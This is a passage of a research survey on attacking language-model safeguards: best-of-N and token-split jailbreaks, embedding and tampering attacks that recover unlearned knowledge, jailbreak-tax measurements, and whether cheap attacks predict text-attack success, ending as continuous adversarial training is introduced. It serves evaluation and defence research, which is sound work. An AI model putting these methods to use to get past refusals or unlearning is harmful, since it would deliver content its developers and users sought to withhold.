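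*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. It also attributes the exponential growth later reported at large N to the limited size of the datasets. In the two-request example, too, the remaining failures disappear quickly once N far exceeds the number of tries the hardest request needs. Extrapolating far beyond the measured range is therefore risky.

Prompts that succeed in this attack don't work reliably either. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful text prompts with ordinary random sampling, the models gave harmful answers only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N tries differ, through random changes to the prompt or randomness in the model or its defences, and recommends reporting how many of the N answers are distinct.

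### Defences that re-split or rewrite the input

The simplest defence against non-canonical splits is to decode any token numbers that a user sends and tokenize the text again. Geh and colleagues note that this loses information when several tokens decode to the same string, and they count 8,381 pairs of such tokens in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. A few hundred tokens that share one string are enough to produce that many pairs. The output is still always canonical, so the duplicates don't give an attacker a way around the defence, but they do cause problems for users who need particular tokens, for example to prepare fine-tuning data. Re-tokenizing does nothing against character edits, because the tokenizer already splits typed text canonically.

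A service can also randomly vary how it splits each prompt into tokens, to try to break suffixes that depend on exact tokens. *Baseline Defenses* tested BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of the merges, against GCG suffixes optimised on the chat models Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives attack success rates with the normal tokenizer and with 40% of merges skipped.

| Model | With GCG suffix | Plain harmful request |
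|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% → 52% | 6% → 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% → 52% | 31% → 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% → 78% | 78% → 73% |

The defence weakened the suffixes on the two models they were made for, but about half the attacks still worked. On Vicuna it also nearly doubled the success of plain harmful requests, as one would expect from Geh and colleagues' experiments. On AlpacaEval, which tests answers to everyday instructions, the defence lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%. It also makes prompts take up more tokens.

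Having another model paraphrase the prompt worked better against suffixes. It cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without a suffix, but answers to ordinary instructions got about 10% worse. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model's parameters can also optimise a prompt that makes that model reproduce the suffix.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that spelling correctors defend against character edits only while the attacker follows narrow rules, such as never adding or removing a space. When they relaxed one of these rules, the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 98%.

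Another option is to train the model on varied splits instead of changing the input. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026), random unusual splits lowered the accuracy of a normally fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on random splits largely prevented this loss and required no extra computation at inference. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) finds that moderate BPE-dropout in training also helps, but high rates hurt performance. Both papers tested ordinary tasks, not refusals.

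Li, Wu and Liu tried the same idea on refusals, with less success. They fine-tuned models to refuse requests with broken-up words. This stopped the attack on three of the five model families, but only by making the models refuse more of everything. In those three families, refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by 19 to 61 percentage points. A second training method, which shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, did not reliably stop the attack in any configuration. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, so fuller training might do better.

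### How much of the gap this closes

Non-canonical splits add almost nothing to a token attacker's power, measured in bits. A 70-character request has at most 2⁶⁹ splits, so choosing one carries at most 69 bits, about as many as freely choosing four tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000. A single freely chosen embedding vector can carry tens of thousands of bits.

Yet choosing how to split the text into tokens raised Llama 3's rate of fully harmful answers from 1% to 24%. Capacity is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse. A few bits may be enough to get past a refusal if they move the input away from the text on which developers trained the model to refuse. An embedding attack may benefit from the same weakness, in which case part of its success doesn't depend on properties unique to vectors.

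Two attacks on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers can be roughly compared. Schwinn and Geisler's improved embedding attack succeeded on 100% of requests, where one success among several answers was enough. Hughes and colleagues used random character edits with 10,000 tries and succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between embedding attacks and text attacks is therefore at most 48 points on the defended model and 6 on the undefended one. These gaps are approximate because the two groups used different requests and judges.

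The text attack takes many queries. Someone running the model at home can easily make ten thousand tries per request, but a hosted service can notice and limit them, and can filter answers before they reach the user. Hughes and colleagues turned off the optional safety filter for the Gemini models, so their success rates reflect the models more than the complete services. An attacker with the weights avoids these limits, but can also attack with vectors, which takes seconds.

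## Whether answers obtained by embedding attacks are correct

An embedding attack lowers the loss on a short, affirmative opening, and a judge then decides whether the rest of the answer counts as harmful. Neither step checks whether the answer is true. Schwinn and colleagues write in the limitations section of *Soft Prompt Threats*, "We did not evaluate if the affirmative response objective leads to more model hallucinations." They add that jailbreak evaluations commonly count a coherent answer as a success without checking that it is correct. The attack looks much weaker in an experiment from the same paper where answers can be checked.

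### Fluent answers to harmful requests

Schwinn and colleagues measured the fluency of answers to harmful requests using perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. Fluent writing usually has low perplexity. The attacks lowered perplexity on every model tested, so they did not turn the output into gibberish. But a confident mistake or a sentence repeated many times can also have low perplexity.

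The paper's appendix includes three answers from Llama 2, drawn at random from those with low perplexity and high toxicity. One responds to a question about a violent crime with a guide to committing fraud. It is fluent, toxic and compliant, but it answers a different request. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens.

Output quality also depended on where the optimisation started. On the models with circuit breakers, starting from one repeated character often made the model repeat that character in its output. Schwinn and colleagues started from an ordinary sentence instead, which gave better text.

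### Fifty-five questions with known answers

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. They designed the attack to make the model begin its response by agreeing to answer, and left the keyword out of this target text. Freely chosen embedding vectors can make even GPT-2 output any text, so if the target had included the answer, a correct response would not have been evidence that the model knew it.

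The original Llama 2 answered 19 of the 55 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). The best embedding attack raised the unlearned model's score to 17 (30.9%), which Schwinn and colleagues describe as close to the original model's.

Some versions of the attack used one set of vectors for all the questions, and others used a separate set for each question. Answers were also decoded from the model's intermediate layers, in case the knowledge was present inside the model but missing from its normal output. The table gives the number of questions whose answers were recovered, calculated from the published percentages.

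| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vectors, answers from any layer | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Shared vectors, normal output only | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Separate vectors, answers from any layer | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Separate vectors, normal output only | 11 | 9 | 8 |

The best result therefore includes answers that the model never gave in its normal output. Counting only the normal output, the best attack recovered answers to 14 questions, or 25.5%. Two earlier methods that read likely words from the intermediate layers, without optimising any vectors, recovered about 4 and 5.

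The keyword test is also generous. When asked for the name of the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model gave a string of emojis, then more emojis as the dog's names in the second and third books, and only then "Fluffy". A reader who didn't know the books would have learned little from this answer.

### A hundred tries against one

The 34.5% for the original model comes from one answer per question. Under attack, Schwinn and colleagues checked the output at each of 100 optimisation steps and counted a question as recovered if the right keyword appeared in any of those outputs. (The main text of the published version gives 20 tries per question, but its appendix still gives 100, and the scores are the same.) Decoding every layer adds as many as 32 versions of the answer at each step.

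As with harmful requests, small chances add up over many tries. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each independent try has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries. It could therefore score higher than a model that is right a third of the time but gets only one try. A fair comparison would also give the original model 100 tries, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report one.

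They did run the other useful control, which was to sample 100 answers per question from the unlearned model without any attack. At each step, the software drew the next token at random from the ten likeliest. The result depended on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. At a temperature of 0.1, sampling recovered 7.3% of the questions, and at 2 it recovered 27.8%, before falling to 9.1% at 10. (No whole number out of 55 gives 27.8%. The nearest is 15, or 27.3%, so the figure may contain a slip.)

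Sampling recovered the answers to about 15 of the 55 questions, the best embedding attack 17, and the best embedding attack on normal output 14. The 95% confidence interval for 17 successes runs from about 20% to 44%, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Schwinn and colleagues also chose the temperature and the number of vectors based on results on these same questions, which favours both methods.

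Using vectors and sampling together recovered 21 questions (38.2%), 6 more than sampling alone and more than the original model got in one try. The paper doesn't give the number of tries in the combined run, so some of the extra 6 may come from more tries rather than from the vectors.

The average accuracy per answer shows more clearly what the vectors contributed. Of the sampled answers, 3.6% were correct, the same rate as for the unlearned model's single answers. Among embedding attacks that produced the agreeable opening, the average was 9.7%. The vectors made a single answer about 2.7 times as likely to be correct, but still much less likely than an answer from the original model.

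The averages also show that the successes were concentrated on a few questions. If every question had a 3.6% chance of being answered correctly on each try, 100 tries would recover about 97% of the answers. Sampling recovered about 15 of 55, so the roughly 200 correct answers in 5,500 tries came from those 15 questions, an average of about 13 each.

Whether the score over many tries is appropriate depends on what the evaluator is worried about. Schwinn and colleagues argue that an unlearned model must not reveal sensitive information even once, however often someone asks. That standard makes sense for a person's private data, which an attacker may be able to check. But an attacker who wants instructions and gets 100 different answers, about ten of them correct, still has to work out which ones are correct.

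### More vectors, fewer correct answers

In all four rows of the table, 20 vectors recovered answers to fewer questions than one vector did, despite the larger search space. The lowest score was 14.5%, or 8 questions, with 20 separate vectors per question. Schwinn and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the vectors fit the target opening so closely that they damage what comes after it.

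The target loss makes this possible because it covers only the opening of the response. A short opening constrains the attack very little, so an enormous number of settings of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, can make it likely. Some leave the model's understanding of the question intact and others disrupt it, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Using fewer vectors, or vectors shared across many questions, leaves less room for disruptive solutions. Consistent with this, shared vectors recovered answers to more questions than separate ones in every comparison.

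Schwinn and colleagues also found that when the attack moved the vectors further, the answers had higher perplexity and fewer of them were correct. This is only a correlation, and it could arise partly because the attack has to move the vectors further on questions that are hard for the model. In the preprint, they say they added vectors after the request, instead of changing the request's own vectors, because of the risk of overfitting.

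Going from one vector to 20 made the ordinary Llama 2 chat model comply with more harmful requests at the first compliant opening, but it made the unlearned model give fewer correct answers. The models and questions differ, so these results don't prove that extra vectors make harmful answers less accurate, but a compliance rate could not detect such an effect.

Vectors can still bring out knowledge that was not in the data used to optimise them. In one test, Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single shared vector on a quarter of the questions, and it recovered the answers to 12 of the other 42 (28.6%). The vector could not have stored those answers, because the optimisation did not use those questions. When they optimised on half of the questions, the score on the other half was 5 of 28 (17.9%). They note that optimising on fewer examples had also helped with harmful requests, but both test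 sets here are small, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Word overlap instead of right and wrong

The second unlearning test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the facts, then made it unlearn 1% of them by either gradient difference or gradient ascent. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted answers less likely without protecting the other 99% of the facts. They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

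Without an attack, the scores were 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. Embedding attacks raised them to between 0.49 and 0.54, and the number of vectors made little difference. Shared vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions scored up to 0.52 on the others.

A higher overlap is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct keyword. If the reference is "She was born in Lima in 1950" and the model answers "She was born in Oslo in 1950", six of the seven words match and the score is 0.86, although the answer is wrong. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answering in the expected form. Schwinn and colleagues also took the score over a set of responses to each question but report no sampling baseline for TOFU, so the contribution of repeated tries is unknown. (They describe the score as the minimum over the responses. A worst-case measure of leakage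 would take the maximum, so this is probably a slip.)

In a last experiment, reported only in the published version, Schwinn and colleagues tried to extract training data from Llama 3 8B. They optimised shared vectors on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, so that the model would predict the second sentence of each pair from the first. On 100 other pairs from the book, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They conclude that embedding attacks can extract training data. However, the score could also have risen because the vectors encoded the book's names and style, without the model recalling any of the text.

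### Recovered knowledge and added knowledge

A rise in accuracy under attack doesn't prove that unlearning had left hidden knowledge in the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tests this with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge. A prefix of real tokens, optimised on only seven of the questions, raised one model's accuracy on the whole set from 39.9% to 53.8%. The paper interprets the gain as knowledge injected by the prefix. Seven questions can hardly contain the answers to all the others, so part of the gain may come from something else, such as the model getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. Embedding attacks could inject more knowledge, because free vectors can carry far more information than a token prefix.

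Fine-tuning attacks raise a similar problem. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining one badly damaged model raised its accuracy on the supposedly forgotten questions by 17 percentage points. But its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26% to 55%, so the retraining had partly repaired the whole model. An evaluator can detect this by testing the model on unrelated questions before and after the attack, and this control would be just as useful for embedding attacks.

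Plain text prompts can also recover much of an unlearned model's accuracy. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), adding Hindi filler text to the questions brought one unlearned model back to 57.3% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 66.5% before unlearning. This was the most effective rephrasing tested, but it did not work on a model unlearned by another method. Only 40% of that model's answers were in the required format, and it scored considerably better on those, so part of its low score came from how it formatted its answers.

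Later studies of unlearning have mostly used other attacks. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tests unlearned models by fine-tuning, by pruning and by decoding intermediate layers, and *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses activation steering, worked examples in the prompt and a GCG token attack. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 measurement of how accurate a model's answers are under an embedding attack, although one may exist.

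### How much accuracy text jailbreaks cost

Researchers have studied the accuracy of jailbroken answers much more thoroughly for text attacks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then wrote and collected 313 forbidden requests that have checkable answers, and a scoring rule that gives credit for substance:

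score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A judge model sets "refused" to 0 or 1 and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The formula uses these two ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that doesn't refuse and gets 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5.

Five people rated 1,361 answers to test the StrongREJECT rule. Compared with their ratings, a search for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rule overestimated it by 0.01. The HarmBench judge, which Schwinn and colleagues used in the published version of their paper, was also off by only 0.01. So their 100% success rates on harmful requests don't have the large bias of keyword tests, though they still come from many tries. A convincing but false answer could also score well under either judge.

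Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. In the first, they used 37 jailbreaks to rewrite forbidden requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In the second, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from a general-knowledge test, rewritten with the same jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

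Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put a number on the loss. They took models that could already solve certain harmless problems and made them refuse those problems, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. A third version relied on the model's own safety training by rewording school maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, with rewordings about unicorns as a control. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only answers where the jailbreak got past the refusal:

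tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Fine-tuning the refusal away barely reduced accuracy, and nor did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. On the reworded maths problems, two attacks got past Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

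Multiple-choice questions make the jailbreak tax look smaller. The 70B model scored 79.2% on the biology questions, and random guessing among four options would score 25%, so a jailbreak that destroyed all of the model's knowledge would show a tax of about 68%, not 100%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by about as much in larger models, up to 405 billion parameters, as in smaller ones. Newer results suggest that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on five biology benchmarks under 28 text jailbreaks, 19 of which disguise the text with a cipher. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning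 and 12.0% on the one that relies most on recall.

Differences between the types of attack may explain much of the disagreement. A stronger model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but it can't restore a detail lost when a question is rewritten. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, which makes the losses smaller. They tested only Claude models, and only on harmless questions.

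None of these three studies tested an embedding attack, and their results support different guesses about how accurate its answers would be. Nikolić and colleagues found that attacks that leave the question unchanged, such as fine-tuning, reduced accuracy only slightly, and Zhu and colleagues found almost no loss from GCG suffixes. An embedding attack that adds vectors after the request also leaves the question unchanged, so it might reduce accuracy just as little. The Harry Potter experiment suggests that the loss could grow with the number of vectors.

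### From a success rate to usable answers

For requests that seek information, a judge's success rate is only one of two factors:

share of usable answers = success rate × share of successful answers that are correct

If the judge misses few harmful answers, an attack's success rate is an upper limit on how often it obtained a correct harmful answer, and the true rate could be anywhere below that. Suppose, hypothetically, that an embedding attack succeeds on every request but only half of its answers are correct, while a token attack succeeds on 60% of requests and 90% of those answers are correct. The token attack would then obtain correct answers to 54% of requests, against 50% for the embedding attack. A gap in success rates between embedding and token attacks could therefore shrink or reverse once someone checks the answers.

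Removing a refusal also can't give the model knowledge it never had. The original Llama 2 got 36 of the 55 Harry Potter questions wrong on its single try, even though the books are among the most widely discussed in the world. A judge model may miss errors in instructions on a specialised harmful subject, and Nikolić and colleagues point out that even human graders need considerable expertise to tell whether such instructions would work.

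Some requests are for text that is harmful whether or not it is true, such as threats, abuse or propaganda. For these, a judge that reads the whole answer comes close to measuring the real harm, and the missing accuracy checks matter much less.

Evaluators could use the design of Nikolić and colleagues to compare the correctness of answers from embedding and token attacks without any harmful content. They would train a model to refuse maths questions, attack it with each method using the same number of tries, and score both sets of answers against the original model's.

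## Whether embedding attacks predict how models fare against text attacks

Nobody can run an embedding attack against a hosted model, but these attacks take little compute and may still help someone choose between models, if the models that resist them best also resist text attacks best. Two studies from February 2025 tested this by running embedding attacks and a set of text attacks on many models and checking how closely the two sets of success rates agreed.

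### Agreement in size and agreement in order

Suppose four models have these success rates:

| Model | Text attacks | Embedding attack | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 55% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| C | 60% | 75% | 3% |
| D | 80% | 100% | 40% |

Linear correlation (Pearson's r_p) measures how close the models come to a straight line on a plot of one success rate against the other. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear trend. The embedding attack's success rate has a linear correlation of 0.91 with the text attacks' rate, compared with 0.81 for the plain request. The plain request's correlation is lower because its success rate hardly changes from model A to model C and then jumps.

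Rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Spearman's r_s is the linear correlation between their ranks. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the number of pairs. The plain request puts all four models in the right order, so both coefficients are 1. The embedding attack swaps A and B, so r_s = 0.8 and τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

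A good linear fit can be used to forecast a success rate, while a ranking can only place a new model between two others. In this example, if the embedding attack succeeds on 60% of requests to a fifth model, the best-fitting line predicts that text attacks will succeed on about 40%.

Neither kind of correlation measures how close the embedding rates are to the text rates. The embedding rates above are 10 to 35 points too high, and halving them all would not change the coefficients.

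### Thirty-three models and seven million tries

Beyer and colleagues pooled six text attacks and ran them on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. They used 727 prompts per request on each model, for a total of more than 7 million attempts. GCG supplied 250 of the 727 prompts, and AmpleGCG, a model trained to write suffixes like GCG's, supplied 200. The rest came from AutoDAN, BEAST, PAIR and a collection of human-written templates.

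They compared this pool with three tests that need little compute. One was an embedding attack, and another sent the plain request once. The third, prefilling, starts the model's answer with a compliant opening and lets the model continue. Some hosted services allowed users to do this, so prefilling can be a realistic attack.

The pool took 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, the embedding attack about 5 seconds, and the other tests about 1 second. For 300 requests, that is six days for the pool, 25 minutes for the embedding attack and 5 minutes for the plain request. The abstract reports a speedup of three orders of magnitude, which is right for the plain request, but the embedding attack is about 350 times faster than the pool.

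Across six model families, the plain request nevertheless ranked models most like the pool did, with rank correlations of r_s = 0.94 and τ = 0.83. Embedding attacks (r_s = 0.79, τ = 0.61) and prefilling (r_s = 0.90, τ = 0.73) did less well. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.83 means that the plain request and the pool order about 92% of pairs of models the same way, compared with about 80% for embedding attacks and 87% for prefilling.

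The embedding attack predicted the size of the pool's success rate better than the plain request did. The plain request usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the pool succeeded on nearly every request, so the relationship between the two success rates isn't linear. Among versions of Llama 3 8B, the plain request's linear correlation with the pool was only 0.62, lower than for the other low-compute tests, although it ranked these versions at least as well as they did.

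The abstract gives a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 for the plain request and embedding attacks together, but the 0.94 belongs to the plain request. The 0.87 presumably belongs to the embedding attack, since the plain request's results fitted a line poorly. An abstract for the workshop version gives 0.86 and 0.97, so small differences between these coefficients don't mean much.

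Beyer and colleagues also checked whether developers could use a low-compute test to decide when to stop safety training. They gave Llama 3 8B between 1 and 300 steps of circuit-breaker training and attacked each version. All three tests tracked the pool. According to the main text, the plain request ranked the versions significantly better than the other tests did, but according to the caption for the same results, the coefficients were similar. They repeated this with training against embedding attacks, but used only four checkpoints, which a useless test would put in the right order one time in 24.

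### When the plain request stops working

With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests did, because a robust model rarely answers a plain harmful request and a small sample often contains no successes. For example, two models that comply 1% and 3% of the time will both score zero on 20 requests about 44% of the time, so the test can't separate them. With 300 requests, they almost never both score zero.

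The problem returns as models improve. A model that complies with one plain request in 1,000 has a 74% chance of refusing all 300, so Beyer and colleagues expect evaluators to need more requests. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures how much probability a model gives to harmful answers among its likely alternatives, instead of looking only at the greedy answer. Several open models refused every request in a standard set under greedy decoding, yet this probability differed between them by two orders of magnitude. The greedy test therefore missed differences between the models, although repeated sampling might reveal some of them without any attack.

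Embedding attacks tend to succeed 100% of the time on every model, so their success rates can't distinguish one model from another. Easley and Farquhar restricted their attack for this reason. The embedding attack in the 33-model study can't have reached 100% on every model, because a success rate that is the same for all models can't correlate with anything.

Embedding attacks are therefore useful when an evaluator has few requests or wants to forecast the pool's success rate. They may also become more useful for ranking as plain requests stop succeeding, but only if evaluators keep the attacks weak enough that the results aren't all 100%.

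### Why a good ranking is weak evidence

The high correlation may arise because some of the 33 models had much stronger refusal training than others, and nearly any test that responds to refusal training will rank such models in roughly the right order. The plain request only tests whether a model refuses, and it ranked the models better than the embedding attacks did. The correlation therefore doesn't show that embedding attacks reveal the same weaknesses that text attacks exploit.

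The wide range of models also makes prediction easier, because chat models with little safety training are easy to tell apart from models trained specifically to resist attacks. About a third of the models are versions of Llama 3 8B that Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned, so the 33 results aren't 33 independent pieces of evidence. Models of similar robustness are harder to rank. In the four-model example, the embedding attack does well overall but ranks A and B in the wrong order.

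To show that embedding attacks add information, a study would have to compare models that do equally well on the plain request and check whether the embedding attack still predicts which of them text attacks will break. Beyer and colleagues report each test's correlation separately, which doesn't answer this.

The choice of embedding attack matters too. In the comparison of four chat models by Li, Fung and colleagues described earlier, the AdvBench success rates of added vectors have a rank correlation of 0.95 with GCG's, while those of vectors adjusted in place have a correlation of −0.2. Four models are far too few to establish either figure, but clearly not every embedding attack ranks models as GCG does.

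Other predictors that take little compute need the same kind of check. *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho) estimates robustness without running any attack, using the margin between refusal scores on generated text. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that scores computed inside a model to detect harmful requests can be low for jailbreaks that work, because effective jailbreaks can suppress the model's internal representation of harm. That result concerns scores for prompts rather than for models, but it is a reason to test a predictor against outcomes.

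### The pool is made of imperfect attacks

The pool's success rate in the 33-model study is only a lower bound on how often text attacks can succeed against a model, and the six attacks ran with their recommended settings instead of settings adapted to each model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that later evaluations found flaws in most of the past decade's seemingly effective defences. If the pool makes a model look more robust than it is, a low-compute test that predicts the pool's results perfectly will make the same mistake.

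An embedding attack might also have a lower correlation with the pool because it correctly detected a weakness. Suppose a defence stops all six text attacks from finding the texts that break a model, so that the pool succeeds 10% of the time while an embedding attack succeeds 90% of the time. Next year, somebody invents a text attack that does as well as the embedding attack. In the study, this model would have lowered the embedding attack's correlation with the pool. Evaluators might want embedding attacks mainly to warn them about weaknesses that current text attacks miss, but a correlation with current text attacks doesn't distinguish such warnings from false alarms.

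The pool also depends on arbitrary choices, such as giving GCG ten times as many tries as PAIR. Each of the 727 prompts got a single greedy answer, so prompts that would have worked only with repeated random sampling counted as failures. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) criticises evaluations that treat sampling as an afterthought and argues for dividing compute between finding prompts and sampling answers.

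Judging errors could even inflate the correlations. The same two classifiers scored all the answers, so if they wrongly flag one model's style of answer, both its plain-request rate and its pool rate go up. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judge models don't measure adversarial robustness reliably. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise the whole evaluation process, and say that noise from small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

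### Attacks inside the model as predictors and as bounds

The other study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, looked for both a correlation and an upper bound. Che, Casper and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to unlearn hazardous biology with eight methods. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one published model, for 65 in total. They attacked each model with five text attacks and six tampering attacks. The tampering attacks perturbed the embeddings or an early layer, deleted the least important weights, or fine-tuned the model on harmless text or on biology papers. Success meant a rise in accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, so this part of the study concerns knowledge, not refusals.

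The embedding attack used one perturbation for all questions, applied to the sentence that introduces them, so that it couldn't encode the answer to each one. The perturbation had a limited length, so it couldn't reach every token sequence. This means the rule that embedding attacks do at least as well as token attacks doesn't apply, so the attack's success rate is not an upper bound on the success rate of text attacks.

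The embedding attack's success correlated with that of the best text attack on each model, with a p-value near zero. Che and colleagues don't treat this as a formal test, because the models are not independent. Eight versions from one training run have a lot in common, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of methods, eight, than to the number of models, 65. The success of deleting weights and of fine-tuning on harmless text also correlated with that of text attacks, so the embedding attack was not special in this respect either.

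The text attacks predicted each other better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Adding tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average text attack's success. It did improve predictions for the strongest text attack, where the correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Among combinations of three attacks, BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack had the smallest error. By R², however, the combination of GCG, PAIR and harmless fine-tuning was better (0.82 against 0.59).

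For a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied an attack that the researchers who built the defences had not seen. The correlations were weaker, and they stayed clear only for weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning, not for the embedding attack. The comparison also used the institute's own biology test, after removing the part of the scores that WMDP-Bio accuracy predicted. The embedding attack may therefore have failed to predict the new attack, the new test or both.

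Fine-tuning on biology papers gave the upper bound. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the institute's attack on 60. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each of five of the eight methods. Random guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 70%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
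|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU (disturbs internal vectors on hazardous text) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR (trains against simulated fine-tuning) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The bound holds in every row but is very loose. Text attacks recovered 2 points after circuit-breaker training and 8 after RMU, while tampering recovered 40 and 31, respectively. A developer who used the tampering results to choose between these two methods would pick RMU, which did worse against text attacks. TAR's resistance is less impressive than it looks, because the training badly damaged the model's fluency.

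Refusals are closer to what embedding attacks are usually used to test, but there is less evidence on them. Che and colleagues ran the same attacks on nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one uncensored version meant to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the five text attacks. With only nine models, a linear correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Fine-tuning again matched or beat the text attacks on every model except the uncensored one. Tampering attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, but they didn't usually beat it.

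### Larger and newer models

A search in October 2026 found no replication of either study on larger or newer models. Later work has used the same kinds of attack to test how well safeguards survive tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) includes embedding attacks in its test suite, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) adapts the attacks by Che and colleagues to models whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. These tests don't depend on a correlation with text attacks, because the person tampering has the weights.

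According to the 33-model study, its models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the relationship could change with size. *JailMeter* (2026) finds that small models sometimes look safer than large ones because they can't follow a complicated jailbreak prompt, so they give off-target answers. Larger models follow such prompts better and can be easier to jailbreak with them. An embedding attack doesn't require the model to follow complicated instructions, so its success rate may not rise with size in the same way. A line fitted to small models could therefore underestimate how often text attacks succeed against a large one.

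## Models trained against embedding attacks and tested on text attacks

To test whether embedding attacks and text attacks exploit the same weakness, researchers train a model to refuse while an embedding attack perturbs its input, then attack it with text. If the training also stops text attacks, the two weaknesses probably share some of their cause. These experiments give better evidence than correlations between success rates, which can't show a shared weakness, because they change one kind of robustness and measure the other.

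### Training on the worst nearby vectors

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT) and a variant called CAPO. Adversarial training is a min-max problem: an inner attack searches for the change to the input that does the most damage, and an outer update adjusts the model's parameters θ to behave well despite it. Each safety example in CAT consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The inner attack changes the request's own vectors:

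δ* = the δ that maximises log p(h | E[x] + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε at every position i

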